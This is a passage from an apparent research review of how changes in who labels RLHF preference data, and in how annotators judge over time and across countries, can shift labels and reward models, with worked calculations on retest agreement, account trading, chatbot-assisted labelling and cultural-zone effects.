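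The effect on labels of replacing generalist annotators with specialists would be hard to measure, because the questions usually change too. For example, a nurse may prefer cautious answers about drug doses more often than generalists would, but comparing their labels would not reveal this if the generalists had judged holiday itineraries instead.

Specialist pools also differ from the old pool in more than knowledge. Mercor claims to accept only 1–2% of applicants, and Bianet describes entry interviews on such platforms in which an AI avatar assesses applicants' speech patterns as well as their technical answers. Such interviews could favour fluent, confident speakers whatever their expertise. Requiring qualifications can also change the mix of countries annotators come from, as with the programming annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference.

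### When the recorded location is wrong

Platforms often pay more for the same task in richer countries, which gives workers a reason to appear to live in one. Dias found a task, photographing one's own identity documents, that paid $25 in the United States, $9 in Brazil and $7 in India, the Philippines and Mexico. Although this was not a labelling task, labelling platforms also set pay by country. A worker only has to claim the better-paid nationality if the platform relies on self-reports, but needs an account belonging to a genuine resident if it checks documents.

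People buy and sell such accounts. For *Scams and Shadow Workers*, AlgorithmWatch reporters joined online groups that traded accounts for Outlier, Scale's platform for training AI models. When one reporter posed as a resident of Spain, a man with a Kenyan phone number started to open an Outlier account in the reporter's name, planning to use it himself or sell it. He hid his location with a residential proxy, which routes internet traffic through a household's connection. A commercial VPN (virtual private network) also hides a user's location, but platforms recognise and block its addresses.

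In a second experiment the reporters pretended to own an account and advertised for someone to do the work. Six people from Kenya replied, and all said they could get round the location checks. One showed a Canadian account he had used the week before, whose owner let him keep half the pay. Another had evidence of working on an Italian account. The reporters thought so many Kenyans might have replied because Remotasks' departure had left many experienced workers without a platform. If so, when a vendor closes a country's accounts, some of that country's workers may stay in the pool even though the country no longer appears in the vendor's records.

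Nobody in the investigation measured how common this trade in accounts is. One trader boasted of preparing ten accounts a day and another complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his, but both work in a trade full of fraud. The reporters paid $100 for an account and received nothing. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts, but did not directly say whether it could be certain that the registered person does the work.

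Even a modest number of false locations would shrink the measured differences between countries. Suppose that 70% of annotators in Canada and 50% in Kenya prefer answer A, and that people in Kenya produce 20% of the labels recorded as Canadian. The recorded Canadian rate would be 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%, so the measured gap between the countries would be 16 points instead of 20. If the platform then banned the false accounts, the recorded Canadian rate would rise to 70%. In the Kitagawa decomposition, this rise would appear as a change in rate within Canada, although it came from a change in who was annotating.

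Family members sometimes take turns working on one account, and when a new person takes over, the developer sees what looks like one annotator changing their mind. When one person works through several accounts, the developer may also count that person's opinion several times and mistake the repetition for agreement between annotators. Identity checks at sign-up would not detect either practice.

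Even a correct location can mislead. AlgorithmWatch interviewed an American student who worked for Outlier from Germany. The student's labels could count as American or German, depending on whether the vendor recorded nationality, residence or the language of the task.

### Annotators who use AI to do the task

An annotator who pastes two answers into a chatbot and submits its choice is no longer making the judgement, but the account, country and payment details stay the same. One who uses a chatbot only to translate an unfamiliar phrase still makes the judgement, although the translation may affect it.

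In an early estimate from 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West reran a summarization task on Mechanical Turk and used keystroke records and a classifier that detects machine-written text to estimate that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. Summarizing is slow work that a chatbot does well, so workers are much more tempted to use one for it than for choosing between two answers. A preference label also contains no text for a classifier to examine. The estimate is now old and is not a rate for preference labelling.

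More recent evidence shows why some annotators use language models. Dias spoke to Brazilian workers who checked posts and advertisements for Meta through the vendor Appen. They had to classify 40 posts an hour, or one every 90 seconds, for roughly ten US cents each, and often turned to ChatGPT when the guidelines were inadequate. Dias does not give the share of workers who did this, and the work was content classification rather than preference labelling. But many preference comparisons take longer to read than a short post, so a strict time limit could create the same pressure.

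Suppose people prefer answer A 70% of the time and a chatbot picks it 85% of the time. If annotators secretly use the chatbot for a third of the choices, the recorded rate is 75%, and the reward gap, which is the log-odds of that rate, rises from 0.85 to 1.10. A developer who chose to use an AI judge could compare its choices with human ones and correct for the difference. But this dataset records all the labels as human, so the developer can't tell which ones to compare.

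The usual quality checks might make the problem worse, because a vendor that keeps the annotators with the highest agreement could favour those who use AI. Two people who each independently prefer A 70% of the time agree 58% of the time, whereas two who consult the same chatbot could agree almost always. If the chatbot's maker released a new version, judgments from many accounts might also change on the same day, which would look like criteria drift even though the annotators' own criteria had not changed.

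### What developers and vendors disclose

Outsiders usually cannot tell which of these changes affected a given model. Dias, citing the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which compares what AI developers make public, writes that large technology companies usually do not disclose their data-work vendors. SOMO had to piece together which vendors the largest companies use. Arends describes how vendors may pass contracts to subsidiaries in other countries or to shell companies, so even a full list of vendors would not show who did the work.

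Workers can't easily supply the missing information. They often sign confidentiality agreements, and many project descriptions identify the client only by a nickname. An annotator may know what the instructions were and how many colleagues left, but not which company's model used the labels. A client that receives only finished labels and a country code for each account knows which model used them, but not how the workforce changed.

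Difallah and colleagues could study Mechanical Turk without Amazon's help because anyone could post a survey there. Outsiders can't do that with a private labelling project. To check for composition shift, they would need to know how many labels each group contributed in each period, not just how many people it had. They would also need to know how the vendor established each annotator's location and whether an account number always meant the same person. HelpSteer3-Preference is more open than most because it includes a breakdown of annotators by country and type of task, but the figures are for people rather than labels and don't track those people over time.

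## Whether the same people keep judging the same way

If a developer kept every annotator for a year, composition shift would disappear, but criteria drift could still change the labels. We can detect this drift with a retest only if we know how inconsistent people are when their standards haven't changed. Retest agreement, or how often people make the same choice again, is usually well below 100% even after a few days.

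### How often people repeat their own choices

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal details they had supplied. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68.0%).

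That sounds poor, but it needs no drift at all. Suppose someone has a fixed 80% chance of picking the favoured answer each time. They pick it on both occasions with probability 0.8² = 0.64 and pick the other answer on both with probability 0.2² = 0.04, so they agree with themselves 68% of the time. In general, for a fixed probability p:

retest agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Working backwards gives the p, and the Bradley–Terry reward gap, that would produce each of the study's results:

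| Original choice | Preferred the same answer again | Implied p | Implied reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 71% | 0.88 |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 85% | 1.70 |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 80% | 1.39 |

It makes sense that people repeat strong preferences more often, and the researchers used only strong ones to test their reward model. But the 15-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points, even before accounting for there being only ten participants. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, so in some of the 24 mismatches they may have lost their preference rather than reversed it.

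We also can't tell from a retest figure whether everyone wavers a little or some people have no preference. If people had firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin on the other 64%, their retest agreement would again be 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 68%. A third round would not help, because all three choices would match 52% of the time in both cases. With a fourth round, all four choices would match 41% of the time for the waverers and 44% for the mixture, but it would take thousands of comparisons to measure that difference well.

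Drift makes annotators switch more often in one direction than the other. Suppose annotators have an 80% chance of choosing a concise answer over a long one in each comparison. If that chance is the same in the second session, they switch from concise to long in 16% of comparisons and from long to concise in another 16%. If it falls to 60%, the switches are 32% and 12%, and retest agreement drops to 56%. Drift can only be detected this way if the pairs have some feature in common, such as one answer being more concise. For the antithesis labels described earlier, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* reports that McNemar's test, which checks for lopsided switching, found none in either annotator.

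Retests can also show how much of the disagreement between people comes from their own inconsistency. *Consistency is Key* (2023) had 16 American crowdworkers repeat four language tasks, such as spotting offensive text, after two weeks. They agreed with themselves 74.2% of the time and with each other 66.7% of the time. So inconsistency accounts for 25.8 of the 33.3 points of disagreement between people, and lasting differences between them account for the other 7.5. The study used texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so both agreement figures are probably lower than usual.

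In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, but the annotators agreed only modestly with each other about overall similarity (0.373 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance). They seem to have had steady but different views. A one-point change would matter more in a preference task, where it could turn "slightly better" into a tie.

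The interval between tests also matters. *Consistency is Key* cites two earlier studies in which people became less consistent as the interval grew, from minutes to days in one and from a week to a month in the other. Some of this may be forgetting, since people who remember their first answer can repeat it without judging again. A developer who retests one group after three days and another after three months therefore can't assume that a difference in consistency is drift. There is also little published data for comparison. A search of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers found only 56 that reported retest agreement.

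### Practice, habit and fatigue

Annotators learn from the work itself. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to identify social influence techniques in dialogues aimed at teenagers. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch.

The average number of techniques people marked per dialogue hardly changed, from 2.43 to 2.42. But the average rose from 2.06 to 2.29 among the psychologists and communication experts, and fell from 2.68 to 2.51 among the teachers, parents and teenagers. The gap between the groups shrank from 0.62 to 0.22, which barely shows in the overall average. People also took less time per text, 5.9 minutes instead of 6.6, and became more cautious in their written comments. They changed from describing a consequence as certain to describing it as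 possible 335 times, and did the reverse 74 times.

Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that the annotators, especially the experts, had become more competent. This is plausible, but there was no answer key to confirm it. The team had also held a question-and-answer session after the first 30 dialogues. They avoided discussing any example texts, but the session may have changed how some annotators understood the task rather than made them better at spotting manipulation.

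Long projects can also make annotators careless. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes three native speakers of Setswana who labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative or neutral in eight batches. Their agreement declined over time, and two of them began to produce runs of the same label, which the team considers consistent with working on autopilot. The best predictor of agreement was how close in time the annotators labelled the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when they labelled it within a minute of each other and 0.65 when they labelled it more than a day apart. A kappa of 0.98 is suspiciously high for sentiment, and the annotators may have been working side by side or comparing notes. If so, some of the decline could have come from the annotators working at increasingly different times rather than from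 changes in their standards.

Severe fatigue within a single session may be uncommon on easy tasks. In the image-labelling data described earlier, average accuracy was 94.9%, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* reports that only 18 of the 2,571 workers had accuracy that fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves. Comparing two long answers is much more tiring than labelling a picture, so the rate for preference labelling could well be higher.

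### The same people two years later

The longest follow-up is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In November 2023, the PRISM project collected ratings of models' answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries. In September 2025, 530 of them, from 52 countries, came back for a new experiment.

The group had become much more experienced with language models. The share who used them daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one fell from 19.4% to 2.1%. Overall, 76.0% used them more often than before and 4.0% used them less. The share who called themselves "very familiar" with the technology rose from 25.3% to 49.4%.

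This group should show whether experience alone changes people's standards. In 2023 each participant had written a few sentences about how an AI model should behave. When the researchers showed people their own statements again, 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed that they still held. The researchers also sorted the specific wishes in the old and revised statements into clusters. Only the desire for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% of participants to 49.8%.

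The 92.0% agreement rate probably isn't a good measure of stable judgement, because people like to appear consistent and it is easier to approve a paragraph you wrote than to notice that you would now write something else. Given the chance, 46.8% of participants edited their statements. Only 8.0% had not agreed that the old version still held, so at least 38.8% of participants both approved their statement and changed it. The edits were mostly short, averaging 121 inserted, deleted or replaced characters. Asking people to write a new statement before seeing the old one would have been a harder test.

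Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not return, and they may have changed more than those who did. If only 70% of them would have agreed with their old statements, the agreement rate for the full 1,500 would be about 78%. More importantly, people can keep the same stated preferences and still label answers differently. Someone can want honest, concise answers in both years but become much quicker to reject an answer as padded.

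The experiment provided some evidence about actual choices. Participants compared four models without knowing which was which. When picking their favourite opening answer, they chose an ordinary Llama model 22.0% of the time and the same model after DPO training on everyone's 2023 ratings 28.5% of the time. They chose a third model, which had also learned from their own ratings, 31.8% of the time, and a fourth, which received a description of them in its prompt, 17.7% of the time.

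So labels nearly two years old still moved a model towards answers these people liked, but part of what lasted may have been a preference for longer answers. The two trained models wrote longer opening answers (about 355 characters, against 306 for the ordinary model), and every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. After the researchers controlled for length, the advantage of the model trained on pooled ratings shrank sharply, although the individually trained model kept a significant lead over the ordinary one.

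The difference between the two trained models was small. After full conversations, people were not significantly more likely to rank the individually trained one first. Kirk and colleagues suggest this is because most people have many preferences in common. Individual tastes may also have changed since 2023 while common ones had not, which would have the same effect. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to ask people to rate some of the original answers again.

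### Can simulated annotators stand in for people who have left?

If a vendor can't bring annotators back, a developer might be tempted to simulate them. Kirk and colleagues tried this by giving GPT-4o each participant's demographics, values and stated preferences and having it play that person. In one version it ranked the four conversations the participant had held, and in the other it held and ranked its own conversations.

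| | Same favourite as the real person | Ranked the first-listed model best | Ranked the last-listed model best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 68.8% (see below) | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| Simulation judging real conversations | 40.1% | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| Simulation holding its own conversations | 32.3% | 44.9% | 7.2% |
| Chance | 25% | 25% | 25% |

In 68.8% of cases, the model a person rated highest was also the one they ranked first a moment later. This figure does not measure retest agreement over days or weeks, which would probably have been lower.

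Across the whole group, the simulations' estimates of the four models' popularity correlated with the human estimates at 0.98 or higher, although the version that judged real conversations swapped the top two models. A simulation can therefore get the average nearly right while being wrong about most individuals. Studying criteria drift requires knowing whether a particular person's criteria have changed, so such a simulation is a poor tool for it.

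Simulated users also favoured standing debates such as universal basic income, while real participants brought up events that happened after GPT-4o's training data ended. A simulated annotator built this way draws only on the profile and on training data up to a certain date, so its judgments can't change in response to anything later. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the researchers note that newer simulation methods are more advanced, so the match with individuals could improve. But a simulation built from a 2023 profile would still need new evidence about how the person judges in 2025.

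### Second thoughts after using an answer

Paid annotators usually judge an answer within minutes and never find out whether its advice worked. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE to collect a later opinion. It prompted people to rate a chatbot conversation straight away. If they later opened an email on the same topic that shared enough words with the conversation, BITE showed them the conversation again and prompted them for new ratings.

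Eight people used it for two weeks, and 71 of their 182 recorded conversations received both sets of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Ratings of trust changed in 40 of the 71, falling in 32 and rising in 8. Ratings of relevance changed in 54, falling in 36 and rising in 18. Ratings of clarity changed in 29, falling in all of them.

The fall in trust was the only statistically significant change among the five qualities tested (p = 0.045), and it is weak evidence. Even if nothing had really changed, five independent tests would have a 23% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. 69% of the conversations were about homework, and a few heavy users could have largely determined the totals. A matching email, such as a booking confirmation, did not prove that anyone had acted on the chatbot's answer, because something else could have led to the booking.

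The interviews explain more than the statistics. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, then learned that the policy had been repealed and lowered the rating. Another consulted several research papers after a conversation about a school project and raised the ratings for relevance and accuracy. Both had learned something new about the answer, so their standards had not necessarily changed. Rating changes of this kind differ from criteria drift, and a retest that gives annotators no new information would miss them. If people often trust answers less after checking them, immediate ratings of convincing answers will be too high, however consistent the annotators are.

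### Is there a preference to measure?

Retests assume that people have preferences that might or might not last. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt this. Their argument runs as follows:

1. RLHF treats a label as a measurement of a preference that the annotator already holds.
2. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many Americans gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Such answers are called non-attitudes.
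3. In other cases people construct a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. They choose differently when a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when it has a "10% mortality rate".
4. A genuine preference should survive a second asking or a harmless change of wording, so inconsistency is a sign that one may be missing.
5. Annotators are often inconsistent, and in a way that pushes the average in one direction.
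6. More labels will therefore not remove the error, and developers should check whether labels are preferences before deciding how to combine them.

The historical evidence for non-attitudes and constructed preferences is substantial, but applying it to RLHF requires a further inference. Choosing between two answers on a screen is more concrete than giving an opinion on foreign policy. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably rest on stable preferences. They are mainly concerned about comparisons involving harm, neutrality, emotional support and other contested subjects.

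Inconsistent ratings are weaker evidence that an annotator has no preference. Someone who picks answer A 75% of the time may have a real but weak preference, as the paper acknowledges, and training on that can be reasonable. The retest calculation above shows why this is hard to rule out. In the paper's most memorable example, one annotator gave the same exchange, "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, scores of 10, 50 and 100. This is one of 44 cases from PRISM in which identical exchanges received scores at least 15 points apart. The team classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, based partly on its own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. Since the 44 were chosen for their large differences, they don't show how common non-attitudes are. Participants also saw up to four answers at once, so a greeting might have scored 100 beside bad alternatives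 and 50 beside better ones.

*PluriHarms* (2026) had 100 annotators each rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100, and used the ratings to show that inconsistent annotators lean in one direction. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the paper measured how much each annotator's scores varied among prompts on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided this by the variation among random sets of that person's scores. A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to the scores. Annotators with lower ratios, whom the paper calls more consistent, rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average.

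According to the abstract, filtering out the inconsistent annotators "flips majority harm classifications for 18.6% of prompts". The appendix says the team repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and counted a score above 50 as harmful. Compared with using everyone, keeping only the more consistent half of annotators changed the majority classification on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and keeping only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, which may be the source of the published figure. If so, the effect of filtering out the inconsistent annotators is 11.3%.

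The effect on average scores needs a similar correction, because the 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves of the pool. The overall average lies midway between them, so dropping the less consistent half would raise it by only about 6.6 points. PluriHarms also includes many borderline prompts by design, and these are the easiest to flip. Keeping a random half of the annotators would also flip some of them, and the number flipped that way is the right baseline for judging the 17.

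### Does filtering remove noise or a kind of person?

The ratio can be high even for an annotator whose judgments are stable over time. For example, two annotators each rate six prompts about self-harm and six about privacy. The first rates by topic, giving every self-harm prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 20. The second rates by intent, giving 90 to the three malicious requests in each topic and 20 to the three innocent ones. The first annotator has a ratio of 0 and the second a ratio of about 1. Each might repeat their own scores exactly a month later, but a filter on this ratio would keep the first annotator and remove the second.

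Some high-ratio annotators were probably guessing. In a separate check on pairs of prompts that the team considered equivalent, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated two differently worded requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and 0, which is hard to explain as a coherent point of view. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, so carelessness can't explain all of it.

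The filter does not seem to remove a recognisable demographic group, since age, education, income, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in the ratio. But the removed half was clearly more permissive about harm, so a developer who filtered them out would end up with a stricter safety model. That might be desirable, but it would be a policy choice even if the developer described it as data cleaning.

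A true retest would be a better filter, because it would keep the annotator who judges by intent. But it could still remove real opinions, since people with weak preferences switch more often than people with strong ones. In a pool where 60 people choose answer A 70% of the time and 40 choose answer B 95% of the time, 44% of all choices go to A. The expected retest agreement is 58% for A's supporters and 90.5% for B's, so a strict cut-off would remove mostly A's supporters and could push A's share towards 5%. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering improves reward models.

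### Strain and severity

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a more specific cause of change, suggesting that sustained stress could alter what annotators reward. Someone who has spent weeks reading about abuse and suicide might start to favour replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over those that move on to practical advice. The stress could come from distressing material in the preference work itself or carry over from a content-moderation job for the same vendor.

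No one has shown that psychological strain makes annotators favour comforting replies in preference labelling. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and the authors say that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited. They offer a hypothesis, a way to test it and some illustrative arithmetic. If a fraction f of the labels come from strained annotators, and strain raises their chance of choosing the comforting reply by δ, the overall rate of choosing that reply rises by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 points, a 50% preference becomes 53%, and the reward gap goes from 0 to 0.12.

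Collecting more labels would not average this out, because the errors all go in the same direction. Shared working conditions would also make it harder to detect. If the judgements of any two colleagues in a group of 200 have a correlation of just 0.1, a workforce of 1,000 made up of five such groups provides as much independent information as about 48 people.

Most of the paper's five predictions concern finished models, for example that they comfort users more on prompts about loneliness than on neutral ones. A company might have designed its model to do that, so these tests can't establish that annotators changed. The most direct prediction is that individual annotators' preference for validating replies grows with their exposure to distressing content. Only developers and vendors have the records to test it. They would have to rule out changes in the tasks, since an annotator who moves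 to a mental-health project sees both more distressing content and different replies.

This proposal can be compared with the measured fall of about 6% in clinical examiners' scores described earlier. A similar fall would matter for absolute ratings, because an answer that would have scored 53 out of 100 would get just under 50 and miss a pass mark of 50. But it need not affect a comparison between two answers, because an annotator who becomes harsher on both by the same amount leaves the gap between them unchanged. The Chatbot Arena votes fit this pattern of harsher judging and stable choices.

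For the rater-state hypothesis to hold, therefore, strain would have to make one kind of answer look better relative to another, which the exam result doesn't show. The 6% can't be converted into a value for δ, but the exam study suggests a way to measure it. A developer could give annotators the same pairs of comforting and practical replies before and after a shift, with some randomly assigned to work on distressing material and the rest on neutral material. If the first group moved towards the comforting replies and the second did not, the difference between the two movements would be an estimate of δ.

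## How judgements differ between countries

When a vendor moves work from one country to another, the labels change only if annotators in the two countries tend to judge differently. The cleanest way to test this is a crossed design, in which every group of annotators judges the same items. In a nested design, each group judges its own items, so the labels may differ because the items do.

Most of the evidence comes from ratings of how unsafe, hateful or offensive a text is. Reward models are trained mainly on preferences between answers, which may not vary between countries in the same way.

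### The main datasets

Few datasets allow such tests. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) reviewed 1,062 candidate records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both the raters' demographics and where they came from.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) has the widest coverage. Its participants, who returned two years later for the follow-up described earlier, started conversations on topics of their own choosing and scored the models' answers. The scores also imply which answers they preferred. But each person rated only their own conversations, and everyone took part in English.

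*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Meta's Community Alignment dataset, in which annotators chose the best of four answers. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can compare their choices.

The other three datasets in the table contain ratings. In D3, from *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), people around the world rated how offensive they found English social media comments. In CREHate, from *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023), five people in each of five countries marked every post as hateful or not. In DICES-990, Americans and Indians rated the safety of adversarial conversations with a chatbot.

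| Dataset | Judgement | Annotators | Where they come from | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Score for each answer | 1,500 | 75 countries of birth | 8,011 conversations, each rated by one person |
| Community Alignment | Best of four answers | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | 233,319 comparisons, some on shared prompts |
| DICES-990 | Safety | 119 | US, India | 990 conversations, crossed |
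| D3 | Offensiveness | 4,309 | 21 countries in eight regions | 4,554 comments, crossed by region |
| CREHate | Hateful or not | 1,061 | Australia, UK, US, Singapore, South Africa | 1,580 posts, crossed |

### Significant differences, mostly small ones

In D3, the average offensiveness rating on a scale from 0 to 4 was 1.19 among raters from Arab countries and 1.13 among those from Latin America. It was 0.80 in both Oceania and the region that Davani and colleagues call the Sinosphere, which includes China. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly.

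With around 150,000 ratings, however, even a small difference is statistically significant. Individual differences explained 39.5% of the variance in the ratings, while country explained 2.9% and region 0.7%.

Some of the country differences may also come from who was recruited. Chinese raters gave the lowest scores, averaging below 0.6, but more than two-thirds of them were between 30 and 50, compared with less than half of the raters in every other country. Davani and colleagues found that the regional differences remained when they left China out.

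In CREHate's best-known result, all five countries agreed on only 56.2% of posts. But each country's label was the majority vote of five people, and the result from such a small panel can easily change by chance. If 70% of people in every country considered a post hateful, a panel of five would call it hateful 84% of the time, and five such panels would all agree only 41% of the time.

Lee and colleagues measured how often groups disagree regardless of nationality by repeatedly drawing two random groups of five from the 25 annotations on each post. These groups agreed on about 81% of posts, compared with an average of 78.8% for pairs of countries. So about 19 of the 21 percentage points of disagreement between two countries would be expected even if nationality had no effect.

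Some pairs of countries differed more than the average suggests. Singapore and South Africa agreed on only 74.0% of posts, while Australia and the UK agreed on 83.7%, more than random groups did. Singapore's labels tended to differ most from the others. It was also the only country where the team recruited annotators through Tictag rather than Prolific or Mechanical Turk, so the difference could partly reflect who uses each platform.

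With even fewer raters, differences between countries cannot be separated from differences between individuals. For *DIASAFETY-CC*, Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar had three volunteers from Nigeria and three from India relabel 1,095 chatbot dialogues. Under the new labels, 959 dialogues were unsafe, compared with 501 originally. But a dialogue needed only three "unsafe" votes out of six to get that label, and some of the original labels came from classifiers rather than people. One unusually strict volunteer could also change many of a country's majority votes.

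### Separating the group from the person

Saakyan and colleagues reanalysed all eight datasets with a multilevel model, which estimates the effects of groups, individual raters and items together. For ratings on a scale, it has this form:

rating = average + group effects + rater effect + item effect + error

- The average is the expected rating when all the other terms are zero.
- The group effects are fixed amounts for the rater's age group, gender, ethnicity and cultural zone.
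- The rater effect is how much harsher or more lenient this person is than others in the same groups. The model assumes that these effects follow a normal distribution around zero and estimates their variance.
- The item effect is how much worse this item seems to raters in general than a typical one. It also follows a normal distribution around zero.
- The error is whatever remains, including one person's particular reaction to one particular item.

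For example, suppose the average rating is 1.0, the rater's zone adds 0.2 and their age group subtracts 0.1. If the rater is harsh (+0.6) and the item is offensive (+0.9), the expected rating is 2.6. If the actual rating is 2, the error is −0.6. For yes-or-no ratings, a logistic version of the model predicts the log-odds of "unsafe".

The cultural zones come from a map by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, based on the World Values Survey. Its first axis runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones. Its second runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. Zones group countries by shared values and history rather than geography, so the Latin American zone includes the Philippines.

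None of the datasets recorded which culture raters identified with, so Saakyan and colleagues had to infer it from geography. They preferred country of birth or longest residence to current residence, because a recent immigrant may not have adopted local values. They also preferred country of birth to nationality, since people with several nationalities may report the one that earns them the most. These choices don't help if a worker is using somebody else's account, as in the trade described earlier.

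Adding the zones to a model that already included demographics significantly improved the fit in six of the eight datasets. The exceptions were DIVE, which contains ratings of AI-generated images, and NLPositionality, where 97% of the raters belonged to a single zone.

The zones reduced the variance of the rater effects only slightly beyond what demographics explained, by an average of 4.64% across all eight datasets. The reduction for one dataset, CulturalFrames, was 18.5%, but because it has a nested design, some of the apparent effect of culture could come from the items. Without CulturalFrames, the average reduction is 2.7%.

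Zones also explained no more than ordinary demographics did. When the team added each separately to a model with neither, demographics reduced rater variance by 5.25% on average and zones by 5.08%. Without CulturalFrames, the figures are 5.4% and 3.2%. The comparison is rough because the datasets recorded different demographics; D3, for example, has no data on ethnicity.

Still, a 4.64% reduction is not negligible. In a pool split equally between two zones, it would correspond to a gap of 0.43 standard deviations of the rater effect. A randomly chosen rater from the stricter zone would then be harsher than one from the other zone about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the zones did not differ.

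### How a small average can hide large disagreements

A zone effect in this model adds the same amount to every item, so disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose two groups rate 100 items. On 90 of them, 20% of each group says "unsafe". On five, 80% of the first group and 20% of the second say so, and on the last five the rates are reversed. Both groups have an average rate of 23%, so the estimated group effect would be about zero, even though the groups' majorities would disagree on ten items.

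The opposite can happen with preference labels, where a large zone effect might not matter at all. Suppose an annotator prefers whichever of answers A and B gets the lower harm score. As with the clinical examiners' growing severity, strictness that applies equally to both answers then cancels out, which leaves:

rating of A − rating of B = (item effect of A − item effect of B) + (error for A − error for B)

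Countries differ in their preferences only if their annotators react differently to particular answers. This model includes these differences in its error term, so the 4.64% does not estimate how much preference labels vary between cultures.

### Items that only one group considers unsafe

To find disagreements about particular items, Saakyan and colleagues divided the cultural map into four quadrants, such as secular with self-expression values or traditional with survival values. They looked for items that exactly one quadrant would judge unsafe. Quadrants are coarser than zones, but they leave more raters in each group. The method works as follows:

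1. For each item, count the votes in each quadrant (n) and how many of them are "unsafe" (k). Leave out a quadrant with fewer than three votes, or one whose raters are all of the same gender or age group (or ethnicity, where the data allowed this check).
2. Treat the quadrant's true rate of "unsafe" judgements as uncertain, with a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution. Calculate H, the probability that this rate is above 50%.
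3. Multiply one quadrant's H by (1 − H) for each of the others. The result, S, is the probability that this quadrant alone would consider the item unsafe.
4. Call the item culturally sensitive if S is above 0.5 for exactly one quadrant.

One comment in D3 called the Roman Catholic Church disgusting and asked when it would "wise up". None of the eight raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant considered the comment offensive, but all five from the traditional, self-expression quadrant did. H is 0.002 for the first group and 0.984 for the second, so S would be 0.98 if these were the only two quadrants.

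In the four larger datasets with suitable data, between 10.9% and 13.9% of items were culturally sensitive. Saakyan and colleagues summarise this as roughly 10% and, in their conclusion, describe it as the share of unsafe items that could be missed. However, the percentages are of all items, not just unsafe ones, and they add together the items flagged by each quadrant. The number of unsafe items a developer would miss depends on which quadrant's raters they leave out. In DICES-990, where each quadrant contains one country, 107 of the 990 conversations (10.8%) were unsafe only to the Indian raters and 23 (2.3%) only to the American raters.

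The cut-off also makes a large difference. When the team required S to be above 0.7, the share of culturally sensitive items fell to about 3%. Some of the items between the two cut-offs were probably flagged by chance. If two quadrants had three raters each, and every rater had a 50% chance of calling an item unsafe, the method would flag 22% of such items at a cut-off of 0.5 and 3% at 0.7, even though the groups don't differ. With more raters, this problem would affect only items that divide people almost evenly. DICES-990 had about 52 ratings per item and its rate was still 13.1%, so small groups can't be the whole explanation. Repeating the count with raters randomly shuffled between quadrants, much as Lee and colleagues did with countries, would give a better baseline.

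On most of the scales, any rating above the lowest counted as "unsafe", so a quadrant could flag a comment its raters found only slightly offensive.

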